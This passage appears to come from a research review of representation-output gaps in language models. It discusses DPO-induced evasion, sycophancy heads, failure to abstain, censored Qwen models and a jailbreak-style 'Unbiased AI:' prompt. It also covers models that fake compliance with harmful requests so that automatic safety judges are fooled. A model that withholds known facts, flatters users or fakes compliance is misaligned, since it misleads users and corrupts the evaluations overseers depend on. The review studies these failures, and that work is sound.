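The researchers created both kinds of failure in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using simple questions about cities, films, players and songs, such as which country contains the city of Loikaw (Myanmar). They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly and unknown otherwise. They then used DPO to train the model to answer some known questions wrongly and evade others, while still answering the rest correctly.

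To check whether the model still stored the facts after DPO, Lu and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. None of the prompts contained the answer. At least one jailbreak recovered the right answer for 75.4% of the questions that DPO had taught the model to get wrong or evade. For the remaining quarter, either DPO had erased the fact or the jailbreaks had failed to elicit it, so they left those questions out of their later tests.

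Steering gave a similar result. It restored the right answer for 47% of evasions and about 45% of wrong answers, but for almost no hallucinations. Steering counted as a success on a question if any of 35 angles produced the right answer. The near-zero rate for hallucinations suggests that 35 attempts rarely produce a right answer by luck. However, a random disturbance might also have weakened what DPO had taught the model. Steering in random directions would test this.

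Researchers can claim that a model had a fact if another prompt or an intervention recovers the right answer without supplying it, but even if every attempt fails, they can't conclude that the fact was absent. Lu and colleagues' definition nevertheless counts every question the original model got wrong as one it knew nothing about. By that rule, Gemma doesn't know who makes the Volvo B58 bus, even though a probe ranked the right answer first. The method can therefore detect only facts that a model once stated and then stopped stating.

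Their classifier separated hallucinations from the other cases with about 90% accuracy, using the hidden state at the name of the city, film, player or song. That early, it may have detected only whether the name was familiar to the model. Cheang and colleagues found that a model can be familiar with a subject and still give a false answer about it.

The experiment shows that DPO can make a model withhold facts it has. But the training pairs rewarded withholding, so the result doesn't show that ordinary preference data has the same effect.

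### Sycophancy

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tested three tuned models on multiple-choice science questions. They kept only the questions that a model still answered correctly after they swapped the options' letters or texts. They then added a user's claim that a wrong option was right. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the claim changed the answer for at least one of the three wrong options on 32.8% of these questions.

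The model therefore stores the right answer and gives it when nobody has stated an opinion. But it may not represent that answer when it agrees with a user's wrong opinion. In Llama, the user's opinion reached the last token of the prompt at around layer 12, while the answer appeared there only from layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and other heads in the later layers retrieved the answer. When the opinion was wrong, probes on the later heads' outputs found the user's answer. The opinion seems to change which answer the model retrieves, rather than hiding a right answer it has already retrieved.

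When the user expressed only vague doubt, asking "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress that answer. This is closer to a representation-output gap, because the model encodes the right answer but gives another one.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the main analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each head, they substituted the output it gave on the prompt without an opinion and measured how far the model's preference returned to the original, with 1 meaning a complete return.

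| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Average effect, base | Average effect, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (opinion) | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late (answer retrieval) | 9 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

They conclude that post-training amplified the part of the mechanism that carries the opinion, and that the mechanism itself already existed. The claim that it already existed is well supported. The size of the amplification is less certain, because the early averages cover the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours that model. Across all early heads, the effects in the tuned model rose only about 1.33 times as steeply as those in the base model.

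The early heads account for a larger share of the total shift caused by the opinion in the tuned model, but this doesn't mean that tuning made the model twice as sycophantic. The comparison used only questions on which both models gave in, so it doesn't show that the shift happens more often after tuning.

The prompts differed too. The base model's prompt included "The answer is (B)." and ended with "The answer is (". Repeating B is a sensible prediction there, because a document that has just stated an answer will probably repeat it. The tuned model got the same wording inside a chat template, where the claim comes from a user who may be wrong. The same heads could therefore be useful in the base model and harmful in the assistant.

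This evidence supports the claim that pretraining supplied much of the mechanism and that post-training strengthened part of it. It doesn't support attributing the failure to preference tuning, because the comparison covers only the base model and the finished assistant. In Pandey's experiments, DPO made two models less sycophantic, so preference tuning doesn't necessarily increase agreement.

### Failure to abstain

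A small experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset. About 1,030 of them have no knowable answer, for example because they ask about the future or a matter of opinion. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The experimenter suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback had biased the model toward giving any answer rather than none.

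The experiment didn't test this explanation. It included no base model, no intermediate checkpoints and no prompt telling the model it could say a question was unanswerable. The experimenter also offered two other explanations: that people rarely write "I don't know" online, and that the probe might detect something other than answerability.

The results also fit the proposed cause poorly. The model declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. If tuning had taught it to answer everything, it should rarely have declined either kind. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since a model can lack the knowledge to answer a hard trivia question.

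It isn't even clear that the model recognised which questions were unanswerable. The answerable questions came from existing trivia benchmarks and the others came from the creators of SelfAware, so the probe could have relied on differences in style. A classifier trained only on the words would help check this. The scoring is also uncertain, because a small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and the experimenter checked only 15 of its judgements by hand. And for a question of taste, discussing several views may be better than abstaining.

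The experiment supports only the claim that a probe could separate the two sets of questions much better than the model's refusals did. The first two questions in the sequence are still open, so it is too early to attribute the failure to any training method.

### Censored topics

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied false statements and refusals by asking two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 90 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the results don't show how often the models mislead users in general.

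The evidence that the models know the facts is strong. Over ten replies per question, the smaller model correctly gave 26% of the facts on the researchers' list. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must have had them already. When asked to judge their own replies as if another model had written them, the original models also recognised false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers used as an uncensored reference.

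The answers also depend on the prompt. One of the most effective prompts dropped the chat format and presented a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" avoids a question about Uyghur culture. It then labeled this the government-approved response and ended with "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. The result shows what the model can say, but the prompt isn't fair because it identifies the model's usual reply as censored. Placing 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question also worked well. Ordinary chat exchanges placed there helped too, so the gain came partly from filling the context rather than from the examples of honesty.

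Casademunt and colleagues describe the models as trained to suppress this knowledge. This is a likely explanation, especially for the refusals, but their main comparisons all use post-trained models. Pretraining could also have contributed to the false statements, if most of the Chinese text about an event repeats the official account. If the Qwen3 base models answered the same questions accurately in neutral plain text, post-training would be the more likely cause.

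Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples made the models more truthful, perhaps by undoing censorship training, but this improvement doesn't show what originally made them untruthful. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced the answers in that set with answers from a DeepSeek model, the models became less honest. The effect therefore depends on the content of the further training, not just the amount.

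A Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer false statements than R1 itself. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those stages either. The evidence supports the claim that the models withhold or contradict facts they know, but whether a particular post-training stage taught them to do so has not been tested.

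### Pretending to comply with harmful requests

Some models respond to a harmful request by pretending to help. QwQ-32B, for instance, described how to make chemicals that don't exist. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing such requests, complying and faking compliance.

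To check whether a wrong answer was deliberate, the researchers used pairs of mathematics problems with the same structure, one about a harmful activity and the other about a harmless activity. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, it probably could have solved both. This is a good way to separate dishonesty from ignorance. The results from the prompt that offered the three choices are harder to interpret, because that prompt included an argument for faking and an example of it. They show which option a model picks when offered all three, not how often it would think of faking by itself.

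The researchers tested whether preference tuning causes this behaviour by comparing SFT and DPO checkpoints from two model families, Tülu 3 and MiroThinker. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each model faked compliance.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 8B | 0.6 | 8.0 | +7.4 |
| MiroThinker 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MiroThinker 32B | 7.1 | 4.9 | −2.2 |
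| Tülu 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.2 | 0.0 | −7.2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and Panfilov and colleagues report no evidence that preference tuning consistently increases faking. (They describe the comparison as covering six checkpoints, but they list five pairs. The same test on the five pairs of averages gives a p-value of about 0.84, so they may have grouped the data differently.)

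This comparison had little chance of finding an effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the average change, calculated from the five pairs, runs from −6.9 to +6.1 points, so the results are compatible with DPO eliminating the behaviour or tripling it. The test also ignores the pairing of each DPO model with its own SFT checkpoint. A paired test that counts increases and decreases couldn't have found a significant effect either, because only three pairs changed, and the p-value would have been 0.25 even if all three had moved in the same direction.

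If other models vary as much as these do, researchers would need about 24 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3 points. They should also choose models that fake more often, because two of these five pairs never did. More runs per model would also help, because the 7.2% for the Tülu 3 70B SFT checkpoint is very uncertain. It is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

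Even a precise result would cover only the step from SFT to DPO. It wouldn't show whether SFT had introduced the behaviour or whether reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has a different effect. The cause is still unknown, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out preference tuning.

### The argument in "The Polite Liar"

DeVilling (2025) makes the much broader claim in *The Polite Liar* that models confidently make things up as a structural consequence of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argues that raters prefer complete, fluent and helpful answers and mark down replies that admit uncertainty. In his account, nothing in the training rewards truth for its own sake, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true,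 whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

He also separates calibration from humility. A model could be 70% confident in each of its answers and right 70% of the time, but still state every one as plain fact. Its confidence would be accurate, but users would never see it. A study that scored only the model's probabilities would miss this gap between representation and output.

DeVilling's argument is conceptual, and he presents his examples as illustrations rather than tests. In one, a user asks for the current time in Tokyo and the model answers 3:47 PM. The user replies that the model has no access to real-time information, and the model agrees and apologises. The model can't have known the time, but its apology doesn't show whether it had represented that it couldn't know. The user had just told it so, and it may only have been agreeing.

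A base model might make the same mistake. In ordinary text, a specific time often follows a question about the time, so a good predictor would supply one. Preference tuning could still make such answers more common or more confident, but the example includes no base model for comparison.

The training experiments by Leng and colleagues and in *Machine Bullshit* support the link between reward and confidence more strongly than Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models does.

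The effect of preference training depends on what raters prefer, so the method need not produce overconfidence. DeVilling's own proposal relies on this. He wants raters to reward "I don't know" when confidence is low and to penalise unsupported claims, which would change the preferences but keep the method. The evidence supports a narrower version of his argument, that preference training will favour confidence over truth when raters like confidence and can't or don't check the facts.

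### Choosing a repair

If the preference data causes the failure, developers should change what the data rewards. They could let raters check facts, or include questions where the best answer is to admit not knowing. The data should also include questions the model should answer, or the model could learn to decline too often. For sycophancy, the preference pairs should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, as Pandey's did.

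Changing the preference data can also help correct a failure that began in pretraining. This may not be enough if raters can't tell what the model knows. Developers could then train the model to match its statements to an internal signal or to a measure of its knowledge, as in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*. If they use a probe as the signal, the model might learn to change what the probe detects without becoming more honest, so they should check the result with questions and probes not used in training.

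Steering or removing a component can help when retraining isn't possible. Chen and colleagues switched off the opinion heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. Switching off a single head raised accuracy after a wrong opinion by up to 44% and lowered accuracy without an opinion by at most 6%. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. This repair may not work against vague doubt, which acts mostly through other heads. Before using it, developers should check that the model still accepts corrections from users who are right.

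If the model lacks a fact, neither steering nor a better link to its hidden states can supply it. The fact must come from training or the prompt, or the model must learn to answer "I don't know."

Researchers should sometimes fix the test before retraining the model. For the abstention failure, they should first add a fair prompt, a text-only control and a better check of the judge. For faked compliance, all the automatic judges that Panfilov and colleagues tried scored fake harmful answers as real. A developer who relied on those judges could train a model to stop giving dangerous instructions when it had only given fake ones. Probes on the hidden states detected the deception more reliably, so developers could use them to check the judges' scores before retraining.
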